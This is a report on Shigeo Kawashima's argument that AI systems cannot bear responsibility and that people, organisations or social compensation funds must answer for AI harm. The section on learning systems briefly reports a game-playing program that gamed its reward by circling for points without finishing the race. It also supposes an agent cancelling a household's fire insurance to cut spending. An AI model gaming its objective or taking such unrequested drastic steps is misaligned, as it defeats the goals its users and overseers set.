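# Shigeo Kawashima on who is responsible when AI systems cause harm

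## Kawashima's work and the ideas it rests on

Shigeo Kawashima is a Japanese scholar of media and information ethics at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo. Since 2016 he has written about who should be held responsible when AI systems cause harm. He holds that an AI system cannot bear responsibility, that people and organisations must answer for faults that can be traced to them, and that society should compensate the victims when no fault or wrongdoer can be found. He bases this position on a theory of what separates living things from machines.

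Suppose a hospital's AI system reads a patient's scan and reports nothing wrong, the doctor trusts the report, and months later a surgeon finds a tumour that the scan had shown. Who is responsible for the error? Toru Nishigaki asks this about AI diagnosis in general in *The Future of Kokoro in the AI Era* (*kokoro* is Japanese for heart or mind). Nishigaki is Kawashima's co-author and founded the Japanese theory of information that Kawashima draws on. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) funded a short project on the same question in 2016. The outline of JST's *Consideration and suggestion on the concept of "responsibility"* lists the possible answers: the developers, the users, the AI itself, or perhaps nobody.

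When an ordinary tool causes harm, it is usually easy to find who is responsible. If a scalpel snaps, either the maker sold a bad blade or the surgeon misused a good one. Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI system that learns from data misses a tumour, because nobody wrote the rule it followed. In a 2019 book quoted by Sakurai (2020) in *AIと倫理* ("AI and Ethics"), Nishigaki and Kawashima write that when a program revises itself by learning, even its designer has trouble predicting in detail what it will do. A patient can therefore be harmed even though the developer tested the system carefully, the hospital had good reason to buy it and the doctor had good reason to trust it. Western philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where an AI system causes harm and no person seems to meet the conditions for being held responsible.

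### Career and writings

Kawashima earned his doctorate in interdisciplinary information studies at the University of Tokyo. He taught at Aoyama Gakuin Women's Junior College from 2017 and then at Aoyama Gakuin University, where he is now a professor in the School of Cultural and Creative Studies. His entry in the researcher database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, *KAWASHIMA Shigeo*, also lists a visiting post in 2026 at Waseda University's institute for next-generation robotics. The keywords of his funded research include autopoiesis, systems theory and artificial intelligence.

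Kawashima (2016) first sets out the theory in *Foundations of the ethical issues regarding artificial intelligence*. He classes the AI of the deep-learning boom with machines that serve purposes set by humans, and concludes that the ethics of AI is ultimately a matter of ethics among human beings. He also warns that people readily treat lifelike objects as persons, and that society will have to respond if too many people grow too attached to AI.

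Kawashima followed with two papers in 2019. *Collective responsibility under AI network* opposes the "electronic person", a legal status for advanced robots that the European Parliament had suggested in 2017, and instead proposes a collective duty to compensate victims. *"Human Orientation" in an AI society* examines a Japanese expert conference's draft principles for the use of AI. Kawashima's main point there is that humans must bear the ethical responsibility for judgments that affect human life and not pass it on to the machine. J-STAGE, the Japanese platform for academic journals, carries all three papers, and the 2016 paper and the one on collective responsibility are free to read there.

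The books are less accessible. For *AI Ethics* (2019), written with Nishigaki, this report relies on passages quoted by Sakurai, who credits them to Nishigaki alone, so they are weak evidence of what Kawashima thinks. *Ethics of Future Technology* (2020) is Kawashima's own, and its publisher has put the opening pages of several chapters online. In the introduction, *求められる先端技術の倫理* ("The Ethics That Advanced Technology Needs"), he treats ethics more as the continuing question of how to form an order than as a list of prohibitions. The publisher's flyer for Kawashima's *生成AI社会* ("Generative AI Society", 2024) gives a table of contents but not the reasoning. Kawashima's 2025 conference talk, *Organizing the Concept of Agents Based on Multiple Levels of Observation*, is the most recent statement of the theory and extends it to AI agents.

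### Fundamental Informatics and neocybernetics

The theory starts from a criticism of how the word "information" is used. Kawashima (2020) traces the problem to the 1940s in *人間と機械との同質性と異質性のはざま* ("Between the Sameness and the Difference of Humans and Machines"), the second chapter of *Ethics of Future Technology*. Claude Shannon, the founder of communication theory, defined information by probability and left out meaning, which suited engineering. Others used the same word for whatever has value for an organism's survival. Once the two uses merged, humans and machines looked like the same kind of device, one that takes in, processes and outputs information. By 1979, the computer scientist John McCarthy could write that a machine as simple as a thermostat has beliefs.

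Nishigaki's remedy is Fundamental Informatics, which his laboratory at the University of Tokyo has been building since the early 2000s. In *基礎情報学の射程* ("The Range of Fundamental Informatics"), he defines information as that which produces meaning for a living thing, where meaning includes value for the creature's life as well as dictionary sense. He distinguishes life information, social information and mechanical information. When a woman reads a novel, the impressions it stirs in her are life information, and they are hers alone. When she puts them into words, which other people can share, she produces social information. If she then emails the words to a friend, software handles them in transit as bare symbols, by rules unrelated to their meaning. Nishigaki calls the symbols in that state mechanical information. The meaning is not lost, since it arises again in the friend who reads the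 message. On this view, computers deal only with mechanical information.

In 2009 Nishigaki recognised that his project belonged to an international current that the literary scholar Bruce Clarke and the media theorist Mark Hansen call neocybernetics. Classical cybernetics, the work of Norbert Wiener, studies how feedback controls a system and places the observer outside that system. In the 1970s Heinz von Foerster proposed a second-order cybernetics that includes the observer in the model. An organism perceives its surroundings in its own way, acts on what it perceives and perceives again. It can never leave this loop to compare its picture with the world as it is, so neocybernetics takes the closed system as its basic model. Besides von Foerster's work, neocybernetics includes the biological theory of autopoiesis and the sociology of Niklas Luhmann, both of which Kawashima uses.

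Nishigaki derives his account of autonomy from the closed loop. A system is autonomous if it sets its own operating rules by reference to itself, so an outside observer cannot strictly predict what it will do. A machine is heteronomous because somebody else supplies its rules, and anyone who knows them can in principle work out the output from the input.

Prediction is the weaker half of this account, because a roulette wheel is also unpredictable but does not set its own rules. *AI Ethics* allows for this in a passage that Sakurai quotes, which treats unpredictability as necessary but not sufficient for free will. The output of learning systems can also be as hard to predict as a colleague's. Nishigaki grants that complexity and opacity make some programs "pseudo-autonomous", but insists that they still lack the autonomy of an organism. That answer requires a way to tell where a system's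 rules come from without relying on how predictable the system is, which autopoiesis is supposed to provide.

### Self-producing systems and made ones

The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis from the Greek for "self" and "making". Their model is the cell, in which chemical reactions produce fats and proteins. Some of the fats go into the membrane, and some of the proteins are enzymes, which drive the reactions. The membrane keeps the ingredients close enough together for the reactions to continue, producing more membrane and more enzymes. The cell replaces its molecules all the time but remains the same cell because the network of production continues. An autopoietic system is a network of processes whose components keep producing the network's components.

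A car also has parts that work together, but none of them makes another. Factory workers built the engine, a mechanic replaces the brake pads, and the running car produces motion. Such a system is called allopoietic, from the Greek for "other", because others make it and it makes something other than itself. Kawashima classes AI systems and robots as allopoietic.

The distinction has little to do with ability. In a table in his second chapter, Kawashima credits both humans and machines with logical inference, learning and the working of neurons, which artificial neural networks reproduce. He also credits both with keeping a steady state, as a refrigerator does, and with self-replication, since a computer that backs up its files copies information much as a dividing cell copies its DNA. Each gets a half mark for autonomy, because the word means something different in each case. They differ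 only in the last row, autopoiesis, and Kawashima notes that no autopoietic machine exists. Conceding so much to machines makes his position stronger than one that rests on something computers supposedly cannot do, since even an AI system that outperformed every doctor would not change the last row. But that row describes only the machines people have built so far, and does not prove that nobody could build an autopoietic one.

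Minds count as self-producing because thoughts give rise to thoughts. A friend's remark disturbs the listener, who forms their own idea from what they already know and remember rather than receiving the friend's. Nishigaki concludes that, strictly speaking, no information passes between minds, and that what people call communication is an appearance of transfer that works in practice.

The case for societies is less intuitive, and Kawashima takes it from Luhmann. In *〈社会─技術〉システムおよび人間という自律的・他律的二重体* ("The Society–Technology System and the Human Being as an Autonomous and Heteronomous Double"), the fourth chapter of the same book, Kawashima (2020) describes a society as made up of communications, not people. One payment leads to another, and one court ruling to the next. The payments continue even if a convenience store changes its cashier or installs a machine instead. Thoughts that nobody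 voices play no part. No one person can steer the whole society, either. Even in a conversation between two people, someone who never stops talking loses control when the other leaves, and no single government or firm commands the world economy.

Kawashima accepts an odd consequence of this, which is that the cashier and the payment machine are both allopoietic from the standpoint of the social system, since both merely supply material for the next communication. Nishigaki makes a similar point about a company meeting. An employee who keeps to the agenda looks to the company like a part that follows rules from outside, even though the employee's own thinking remains self-directed. How a system is classified therefore depends on the observer's standpoint, and Kawashima makes the same point about AI agents in the 2025 talk. People and AI agents can look symmetrical to an observer who watches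 how they deal with others, but the symmetry disappears once the observer asks how the inside of each system comes about.

Theorists in this tradition disagree about whether societies are self-producing. According to Nishigaki, Maturana wanted to extend autopoiesis to social systems, while Varela reserved it for cells and other biological systems and preferred to call societies merely "autonomous". The dispute does not affect the contrast between a person and a program, since both men counted organisms as autopoietic. It does matter for Kawashima's view of society as a self-producing system in its own right, which depends on Luhmann's extension of autopoiesis to social systems.

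He needs that picture to describe what happens when programs are connected. A single piece of software is allopoietic, and somebody can control it. On 6 May 2010, many trading programs, each built to protect its owner's money, reacted to one another's sales, and the Dow Jones average fell by more than nine per cent within minutes, too fast for people to step in. Kawashima says the autonomy lay at the level of the social system the programs were part of, and he does not conclude that the programs themselves had come alive. Many parties contribute to a crash of this kind, and possibly none of them is the culprit. He had already proposed collective responsibility for such events in 2019.

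### Four meanings of "responsibility"

Kawashima uses "responsibility" both for what a wrongdoer bears and for what society owes a victim. These meanings are very different, and the hospital case shows two more.

One kind of responsibility is simply causing the harm. We can say that the AI system's output led to the missed tumour, as a storm leads to a flood, without blaming anyone.

Culpability, or deserving blame, also requires intent or negligence. The legal scholar Takehiro Ohya, whom Sakurai quotes, describes modern law as a chain from will to act to responsibility. Under civil law, people are responsible for what they chose and for the care they failed to take, but not for what no reasonable person could have prevented. A doctor who ignored a warning on the screen would be culpable, but one who had no reason to doubt the report would not. People speak of a gap in cases like the second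 doctor's.

Even a blameless hospital may owe the patient an explanation of what happened and why it relied on the system. This duty to explain is accountability, and Sakurai holds that managers and officials who use AI must be able to explain themselves when asked.

Finally, somebody has to pay for the late treatment, and whoever pays need not have done anything wrong. Under strict liability, a manufacturer compensates the victim without proof of negligence. Under a no-fault scheme, the money comes from a common fund. Collective responsibility, in Kawashima's sense, is also a duty to compensate the victim without being guilty.

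## Why he holds that an AI system cannot be responsible

Kawashima accepts that an AI system can cause harm, as a storm can. He denies that the system can deserve blame for the harm, and has done so since his 2016 paper. The argument there has four steps:

1. Only a system that produces itself, as living things do, can meet the conditions for responsibility.
2. The AI systems of the deep-learning boom do not produce themselves. They serve purposes that people set, and people also supply their data, software, tuning and hardware.
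3. These systems therefore fail the conditions for responsibility.
4. The ethics of AI therefore comes down to ethics among human beings.

In the hospital case, the developers chose the goal of finding tumours, radiologists labelled the scans the system learned from, and someone decided how suspicious a shadow must look before the system reports it. If that setting was wrong, the ethical questions are why that person chose it and who checked it. Kawashima concludes only that it is difficult to impose responsibility on such systems, and he limits this claim to the AI of this boom.

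Many people feel differently about machines, as Kawashima expects. In the second chapter of *Ethics of Future Technology*, he links the feeling partly to religion. In the West, making life is considered God's work, so the story of Frankenstein's creature has to end badly. In Japan, people have long seen spirit in mountains, stones and animals, and some extend it to technology, which helps explain why the cartoon robot Astro Boy and the robot dog AIBO were welcomed there. The Kyoto philosopher Yasuo Deguchi (2023) goes further in *WEターン* ("The WE-Turn"). He uses "e-person" for robots, avatars and AI systems that behave as if they had personhood, and describes communities in which humans and e-persons are both leading members. His e-person is a social role, distinct from the European Parliament's legal status.

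Kawashima thinks society may have to respond to people's affection for machines, but that affection would not make a machine something that produces itself. Apologies are a useful test of whether a machine can take responsibility. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay produced hate speech in 2016, Microsoft apologised, as the philosopher Makoto Kureha (2022) points out in *ロボットは謝るべきか?* ("Should Robots Apologise?"). Kureha also cites a manga in which a character shouts that an apology from a program is insincere and demands to see a human. Yet Kureha lists experiments in which a robot's apology helped to restore trust or keep a conversation going. Kawashima can accept those results, because an apology can soothe the listener even if nobody has taken responsibility.

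### The case against electronic persons

In February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics, based on a report by the Luxembourg member Mady Delvaux. Paragraph 59 asked the European Commission to examine six legal solutions, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last, 59(f), was to create a special legal status "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which never proposed such a status.

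In April 2018 more than 150 experts in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter to the Commission against the idea. They wrote that it was based on an overestimate of what robots can do and on the false assumption that nobody could prove who was liable for the damage. They also found that no existing model of legal status would fit. If the law treated robots like natural persons, robots would acquire human rights. If it treated them like companies, each robot would need human beings to represent and direct it.

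In 2019, Kawashima gave three reasons for opposing the proposal to give robots the status of persons. He argued that calling a machine a person misdescribes it, because a machine does not produce itself. He also argued that the status weakens the responsibility of makers and users, even when a defect is plainly their fault, and that it is unnecessary because a society can compensate victims from a common fund without it.

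The last reason is hard to dispute, because the Parliament's own list included the compensation fund separately. The misdescription is less damaging than Kawashima suggests. In March 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, with two human guardians to act for it. The river does not produce itself in his sense, but nobody concludes from the law that it can be blamed for a flood. Kawashima could reply that robots are different because people are already inclined to treat them as persons, and a legal title would encourage this. He does not make this reply himself, but it follows from what he says about affection.

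His worry about makers and users matters most in practice. Suppose a company sells a delivery robot knowing that its brakes fail in the rain. If the robot is the liable party, the victim claims against the money held in the robot's name, and the company may lose only what it paid in. Kawashima argues that wrongdoers must bear ethical responsibility, because otherwise deliberate crime and negligence would go unchecked and developers would have less reason to improve their products. But 59(f) did not exempt makers from liability, and a legislature could make the robot and its maker liable together. Another item, 59(c), would have limited the liability of makers and users who paid into a compensation fund or jointly took out insurance. So a fund can also reduce what makers and users owe, unless the law keeps them liable for their own faults, as Kawashima wants.

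Ohya adds that, in practice, robots that share a network and receive constant updates are hard to single out. A household robot that runs on the same remote model as ten thousand others might injure a child on Monday and receive new software on Tuesday. A court would then have to decide whether the defendant is the robot's body, the model on the server or the software version that no longer exists. Autopoiesis theory explains why this problem seldom arises with people, since an organism produces its own boundary, while someone else has to draw a robot's. The law could still draw one by decree. A company stays the same company on the register when its staff and premises change, and paragraph 59 also proposed a register of robots.

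By 2020 the Parliament had dropped the idea. In its resolution of 20 October on civil liability for AI, it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. Kawashima had reached the same conclusion, but the Parliament's reason is about who causes the harm and does not depend on any theory of life.

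### Nature or convention

Producing oneself cannot be enough for responsibility, since bacteria and dogs do it too. At most it is a necessary condition, and Kawashima has to explain why, because how a system comes into being is a matter of biology and engineering, while people blame one another under rules they could change.

One explanation is that AI systems lack free will. If modern law holds people responsible for acts that come from their will, as Ohya describes it, then AI systems cannot be blamed because they have no will, and autopoiesis matters only as a sign that a will might be present. The argument would then depend on a modern convention. Kawashima himself says that attributing clear faults to particular people and organisations has been the custom since the modern era began and would be difficult to change. That is a good reason to be cautious about reform, but it does not prove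 that a machine could never be responsible.

He could give a better explanation, though this one is a reconstruction. An organism has to keep producing itself or it dies, so things can go well or badly for it, and it has purposes of its own. When we blame people, we object to the purposes they acted on or to the care they failed to take, and we expect them to mind. An AI system that misses a tumour loses nothing by it. The purpose it failed to serve belonged to the hospital, and if the hospital deletes the system, nobody has been punished. This explanation does not require free will, and it makes autopoiesis matter to the argument. It also makes the argument depend heavily on the claim that an AI system's purposes always belong to somebody else.

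### Why a company and not an AI system?

Kawashima wants organisations to answer for their faults, even though companies, like AI systems, are not organisms. The 2016 paper distinguishes AI systems from both natural persons and juridical persons, such as companies. Luhmann's theory gives him a way to explain how AI systems differ from companies. In that theory, a company produces itself because it consists of decisions that lead to further decisions, which is not true of an AI system.

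This answer relies on the extension of autopoiesis to societies, which Varela rejected. It also applies to systems that nobody would hold responsible. In the fourth chapter of the 2020 book, Kawashima counts an online pile-on against one person as a self-moving system, in which people's posts are the raw material and the exchange continues by itself. We would hold the people who wrote the posts responsible, and perhaps the platform that spread them, but not the pile-on. The same goes for the stock market in the crash of 2010. If some self-producing social systems can be responsible and others cannot, something other than self-production must make the difference.

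A company's legal organisation gives it a registered name, assets, and officers who can decide on its behalf and appear in court. In *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), the philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White argue that the law could provide much the same for AI systems. They hold that a legal system grants legal personality when it is useful, and that no discovery about a thing's inner nature settles whether it should have it. Their more modest proposal is to treat an AI system as the legal agent of whoever operates it, so that a contract it concludes binds the operator. Roman law did something similar with slaves, who could do business for their masters without being legal persons. Chopra and White think full personality would make sense for a system that could obey legal duties, respond to penalties and control property.

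Kawashima could accept the modest proposal, since the operator would stay responsible. He could argue against full personality by saying that a company organises people who have something to lose, though this too is a reconstruction. A prosecutor can question a company's directors, and a fine costs its shareholders money. An AI system with a bank account has no such people inside it, and if the law puts people behind the system, it might as well hold them liable directly. The open letter of 2018 made nearly the same point. This argument is better than the one from Luhmann, but it relies on companies containing human beings and would work equally well if companies did not produce themselves.

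### Learning systems and AI agents

In 2016 Kawashima wrote that AI systems must give outputs according to the purposes humans have set. They do not always do so. In December of that year, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* a program they had trained to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it for points. It learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets again and again, and outscored human players without finishing.

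AI agents take over still more of the choices. In *AIエージェントの実用化に向けた論点の整理* ("Sorting Out the Issues for the Practical Use of AI Agents"), Matsushita (2026) of JIPDEC, a Japanese foundation for the digital economy, describes a move from AI that people use to AI they entrust with work. A person gives the agent a goal and sees only the result, while the agent plans the steps, searches the web, rearranges a calendar or even completes a purchase. Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University, expects AI to become more independent than these agents. In *人とAIの共生がもたらす社会変容* ("Social Change Brought by the Coexistence of People and AI"), Kurihara writes that the age of AI as a tool is ending, and that general-purpose autonomous AI will have purposes and choose suitable actions without detailed instructions.

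Kawashima can answer Matsushita fairly easily. If someone asks an agent to cut the household's spending and it cancels the fire insurance, the agent chose the cancellation, but only as a means to a goal that a person had set. Kurihara's forecast is harder to answer this way. If a system kept a standing purpose for years and worked out for itself what that purpose required, its designers would be only a distant source of what it did. Kawashima would then have to say that a purpose installed by others never becomes the system's own. But people also get many of their purposes from parents, schools and employers, so he would need to appeal to an organism's stake in its own survival to distinguish people from such a system.

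A related test of a machine is that the same input gives the same output, but current systems do not fit it very well. A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. Engineers can often remove that variation by fixing the random numbers. The test is harder to apply to an agent that keeps a memory, because its earlier actions affect its later responses. Von Foerster called a device whose output depends only on the present input a trivial machine, and one whose internal state changes as it operates a non-trivial machine. Even if a non-trivial machine follows fixed rules, an observer may be unable to work them out from its behaviour.

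The test still works if the agent's whole memory, and everything it reads, count as part of the input. But then it might apply to human beings as well, since someone with exactly the same brain, memories and surroundings might also do the same thing. Kawashima's argument is stronger without the test. In the 2025 talk on agents, he relies on how the inside of a system comes about, which does not require the system to be predictable.

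The claim that people supply the software has also weakened. AI systems now write much of their developers' code, so a developer is no longer simply the author of the program. But an AI system that writes code for its successor is making something other than itself, and it still runs on chips and electricity that others provide. In his table, Kawashima had already accepted that machines can copy themselves, but he did not call them self-producing. On his theory, a system that continually rebuilt its own software and hardware to keep itself going could no longer count as a mere machine.

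Kawashima has not softened his distinction between humans and machines in response to generative AI. The title of the relevant chapter in the 2020 book placed humans and machines between sameness and difference. The second chapter of his 2024 book on generative AI is called "The Essential Difference between Humans and Machines".

### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders challenge the last step of the argument, that the ethics of AI comes down to ethics among humans. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they call something an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. If it can also do moral good or evil, it is a moral agent, whether or not it has a mind. Naomi Nemura, a philosopher at Nihon University, summarises a later text in which Floridi gives the example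 of a search-and-rescue dog. The dog thinks it is playing a game, and nobody holds it morally responsible, but it helps save lives and is a source of good. Floridi calls this accountability, which Nemura translates as responsibility for results. Floridi does not use the word to mean a duty to explain.

Kawashima's disagreement with Floridi and Sanders is narrower than it first appears, since they do not say that a program can be guilty either. They want terms for judging and correcting what a program does. The sanctions they propose are to modify a harmful program, disconnect it from the network or delete it. Kawashima could call these measures maintenance and ask which people should have carried them out sooner.

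Kawashima's own published criticism addresses Floridi's wider philosophy, in which everything that can be described as information has some moral value. He objects that this groups people with computers only because the word "information" covers both, and notes that Floridi himself denies that computers can handle meaningful information. This is a fair objection to the wider philosophy, but it doesn't refute the 2004 argument that a system's conduct can be good or bad, whatever the system is made of.

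In *ロボット倫理はどこに向かうのか* ("Where Is Robot Ethics Heading?"), Nemura draws on Michel Foucault and the posthumanist Pramod Nayar to argue that people and things become moral agents through how they deal with one another, especially in language, and not through any inner property. Whether a robot is a moral agent then depends on its relations with the people around it, and a robot that talks with them cannot be ruled out in advance. Nemura concedes that societies founded on Enlightenment ideas of human rights currently recognise only certain human beings as moral agents. Nemura makes a stronger claim about moral patients, the beings that others must treat with consideration, and holds that communicating robots already call for that status.

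Nemura also objects to Nishigaki's use of autopoiesis. Nishigaki had accused Floridi of treating human beings as God's stewards, entitled to sort and manage everything else. Nemura replies that Nishigaki does the same when he uses autopoiesis to separate living things from machines once and for all. Nemura argues that a biological theory is also the work of people in a particular time and culture, so it cannot supply a boundary that holds for every purpose. Nemura would draw provisional boundaries and revise them as practical concerns change.

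The objection also applies to Kawashima, but his own work offers an answer, since he already holds that the classification of a system depends on the observer's standpoint and does not claim to classify systems independently of any observer. He still has to explain why the standpoint that looks at how a system comes about should decide who is responsible. He could say that blame concerns where an act comes from, which an observer who sees only the conversation between a robot and its owner cannot tell. This reply is a reconstruction, and it concedes part of Nemura's argument, because choosing a standpoint in order to assign blame is a practical decision that biology alone does not settle.

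## How he divides responsibility among developers, operators, users and society

Since Kawashima holds that no AI system can take the blame, he needs a way to decide which people answer for the harm it does. His two papers of 2019 supply one between them, and it works as a procedure:

1. People take responsibility for any decision that weighs on human lives, even if an AI system recommended it.
2. If a person or organisation is clearly at fault, that party answers for the harm.
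3. If nobody can find a fault or identify a wrongdoer, society compensates the victim.

The procedure sets no fixed shares for developers, operators and users, and Kawashima offers no formula for dividing the damages among them. If a developer trained a medical system on mislabelled scans, a hospital ran it on scanners it was not suited to, and a doctor ignored its warning, each would answer for their own fault. Japanese law helps the patient because a victim of joint wrongdoing can claim the full damages from any one of the parties responsible.

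### Decisions that weigh on human lives

Kawashima sets out the duty to take responsibility for such decisions in the paper on human orientation. It examines draft principles in which Japan's Conference toward AI Network Society treated human intervention in automated judgments as a matter of fairness. He bases the duty on his theory of living things, which holds that every person is a unique bundle of self-producing systems, so someone of the same kind must take responsibility for an important decision about a person. He also wants the fairness principle to protect people from being shut out of society, as might happen to a tenant whom every landlord's software rejects.

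This rule determines who answers for a decision, but not how they reach it. A bank may use software to score loan applicants as long as someone at the bank answers for each refusal. The bank can easily meet this requirement formally, but a loan officer who approves four hundred scores a day isn't really making the decisions they sign.

Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (2026) addresses a similar problem in *AI利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* ("Guide to Civil Liability in the Use of AI"), which explains how existing law applies when AI harms a third party. It distinguishes AI that assists a person's judgment from AI that replaces that judgment. A person using assisting AI makes the final decision and owes the same care as they would without the AI.

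The ministry's staff used delivery-route software as an example of assisting AI in *事務局説明資料* ("Briefing by the Secretariat", 2025), written for the study group that produced the guide. In the example, a driver on a tight schedule hesitates at a narrow, rough road but follows the software's route. A wheel slips off the edge, and a customer's goods break. The driver and the haulage company would normally be responsible for the damage, and the software's developer only in exceptional cases. A court in Fukushima took a similar view in 2018 when it rejected a claim against the makers of a car navigation system that had sent a driver down a narrow road with overhanging trees. The study group heard one doubt about this approach, which was that people pay less attention when they work alongside a very capable AI, so it may be unfair to blame a professional automatically for missing its mistake.

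AI counts as substituting only if there is a real need for it, for instance because people could not handle the volume of work, and it is at least as accurate and safe as an ordinary person doing the same job. The ministry bases the legal consequence on cases about cash machines. Bank staff do not check each withdrawal, so when a thief uses someone else's card and PIN, the Supreme Court considers whether the bank took enough care in setting up and running the whole system. Likewise, a company that uses substituting AI must build a sound process around it and keep monitoring its performance, but need not check every output.

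Kawashima can accept this only if someone can answer for a decision by answering for the choice to delegate it. That seems enough for sorting parcels. But if such a system refuses someone a loan, nobody has considered that person's case, which seems close to what he wanted to prevent.

### When someone is at fault

Kawashima's reasons for making wrongdoers pay are to deter future harm and to motivate them to improve their products. Victims also have a sense of justice, which a payment from a public fund would hardly satisfy if everyone knew who had done the damage.

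Several companies may have contributed to a system, and the ministry's staff divide duties among them according to what each could control. In another of their examples, a lawyer relies on an AI service that cites nonexistent court cases, and the client loses. The lawyer is responsible to the client for failing to check. The company that built the service may also be at fault if it advertised high accuracy but did not mention that its database had nothing on that area of law. The underlying language model's developer may be at fault if it failed to warn that heavy extra training in one field would make the model invent facts in others.

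Fault can also begin long after a product's launch. In one of the guide's examples, an estate agency's screening software gradually develops a bias against certain people. Neither the agency nor the developer was negligent at the start if nobody could have foreseen the bias. Once monitoring would have revealed it, both may be at fault if they do nothing, and a developer that never monitored the software may be at fault too. The ministry expects the developer to notice sooner because it knows more about how the software works. Neither the ministry nor Kawashima assigns each party a percentage of responsibility, but these examples give courts guidance that his procedure lacks.

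### Harm without a culprit

When no wrongdoer can be found, society pays for the harm. Kawashima expects this to happen more often in AI networks, where connected AI systems act on one another's outputs.

The sociologist Charles Perrow explained why such failures happen in *Normal Accidents* (1984). One of his main cases was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. A valve stuck open, but a light on the control panel made it appear closed, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. Perrow called such accidents normal because some systems will produce them sooner or later. In these systems, the parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. The stock-market crash of 2010 had both features.

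Koichi Hori (2018), an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, applies the same idea to AI in *人工知能として認識されない人工知能の埋め込まれる社会に向けて* ("Towards a Society with Embedded AI That Nobody Recognises as AI"). Even if developers follow good guidelines and each system is sound, the systems may behave unexpectedly when they interact. Hori concludes that society should consider new ideas of responsibility and rights in advance.

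Kawashima explains why no single developer could be expected to prevent such harm. In *〈社会─技術〉システムおよび人間という自律的・他律的二重体*, he points out that even sending data over the internet depends on routers, domain names, encryption and shared protocols, and that nobody can oversee all of it. Developers control their own programs, but they have to follow common standards or nobody will use what they make. He therefore calls the development of technology a collective act, which helps to explain why he wants society, rather than whichever firm was closest to the accident, to compensate victims. His practical reason is also that people might turn against developing or using AI at all if victims went uncompensated.

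The money could come from taxes, insurance or a levy on the industry. Kawashima cites existing no-fault schemes as precedents, and Japan has schemes funded in each of these ways. Public money compensates people injured by routine vaccinations. Drug companies pay into a fund for patients who suffer serious side effects from medicines they took correctly. Maternity clinics pay insurance premiums so that a family whose child develops severe cerebral palsy in connection with the birth can receive 30 million yen without proving that anyone made a mistake.

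The choice between a tax and a levy affects Kawashima's aim of keeping developers motivated. A tax costs a careless developer no more than anyone else. A levy can charge more to the developer whose system caused the harm, as the drug fund does to the company whose medicine caused the injury.

Collective responsibility covers only compensation, whereas theories of distributed responsibility spread moral responsibility itself across those involved. A payment from the fund does not end anyone's accountability, so the hospital would still owe its patient an explanation. The maternity scheme could be a model for providing one, since its experts also investigate what happened and report to the family and the clinic.

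Money is a poor remedy for some harms. If several AI systems pick up a false accusation from one another and repeat it, paying the victim will not clear their name. Kawashima proposes a body to correct falsehoods that AI spreads. It would have to decide quickly what is false and get the correction to every system repeating the falsehood, so it would need powers that a compensation fund does not.

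### The hacked car

The Japanese government adopted a similar rule in its April 2018 outline on automated driving. Suppose a hacker takes control of a self-driving car and it hits a pedestrian. Normally the owner is liable and compulsory insurance pays, unless the owner can show, among other things, that they took proper care and that the car had no defect.

Under the outline, an owner who neglected necessary security measures, for example by never installing an update, cannot pass the cost to the public. If the owner took those measures and is not liable, the case resembles one in which a thief was driving, and the pedestrian claims from a government programme that already pays victims of hit-and-run drivers. Motorists fund the programme through their compulsory insurance premiums, and the government can try to recover the money from the hacker.

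The pedestrian does not have to wait for an arrest, and a careless owner is still held responsible. But this case has a culprit, even though the police have not found them, while a crash among trading programs may have none. It is also fairly easy to check whether an owner installed an update, and much harder to check whether any of twenty firms should have foreseen how its program would react to the other nineteen.

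### Strict liability

Kawashima's procedure moves straight from a party at fault to society, and strict liability offers a route between them.

The ministry's guide illustrates this with an example about visual inspection. A company checks handbags for a manufacturer using X-ray machines and AI. The AI screens the images and passes the doubtful ones to human inspectors, which is more accurate than using people alone and takes about half the time. One day the system misses the tip of a cutter blade, and the blade injures a customer.

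The ministry thinks this AI would probably count as substituting. The inspection company is not negligent if it designed the process well, used trained reviewers and kept checking the AI's performance. The developer is unlikely to be liable if the AI did at least as well as an ordinary inspector and met the contract. The customer can still claim from the manufacturer, which is strictly liable for selling a bag with a blade in it.

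If fault means carelessness, Kawashima's procedure would leave the public fund to compensate this customer, even though there is an obvious company that could pay. He could avoid that by counting a defective product as a fault of its maker. His abstract allows this reading because it refers to the "defects" of a person or organisation, but the rule would then cover parties who are not culpable.

Japanese product liability law imposes strict liability only for movable goods, so it applies to the AI inside a robot but not to a program sold on its own. The patient whose tumour a diagnostic program missed would have to prove negligence or rely on a contract. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, in force since December 2024, treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after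 that date. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. A developer could therefore be liable for foreseeable problems in an AI network without having been negligent.

A system can do harm without being defective. A program that finds more tumours than any doctor will still miss some, and a court may decide that patients could not reasonably expect it to do better. Japanese makers are also not liable if the scientific knowledge available at delivery could not have revealed the defect. No Japanese court has yet accepted that defence, but the ministry thinks it could apply in some AI cases.

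The EU directive also leaves some victims uncovered. It allows member states to set up compensation schemes, preferably without public money, for people injured by a defective product when no company is liable or the liable company is insolvent. Strict liability therefore leaves fewer cases for Kawashima's fund but does not make it unnecessary.

### Who decides that nobody was at fault?

Somebody has to decide when to stop looking for a wrongdoer, and the companies under suspicion hold most of the evidence. According to the ministry's staff, in the case of the invented court rulings, the lawyer has the questions and answers, the service's developer has the record of what its database search returned, and the maker of the language model has its own risk assessments. The client has almost none of the evidence. A court can order a party to hand over some of these records, but the staff expected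 disputes about which ones. In a summary of the ministry's guide, the lawyers Nobuto Shirane and Tatsushi Yasuda (2026) also note that it is hard for victims to prove negligence or a defect.

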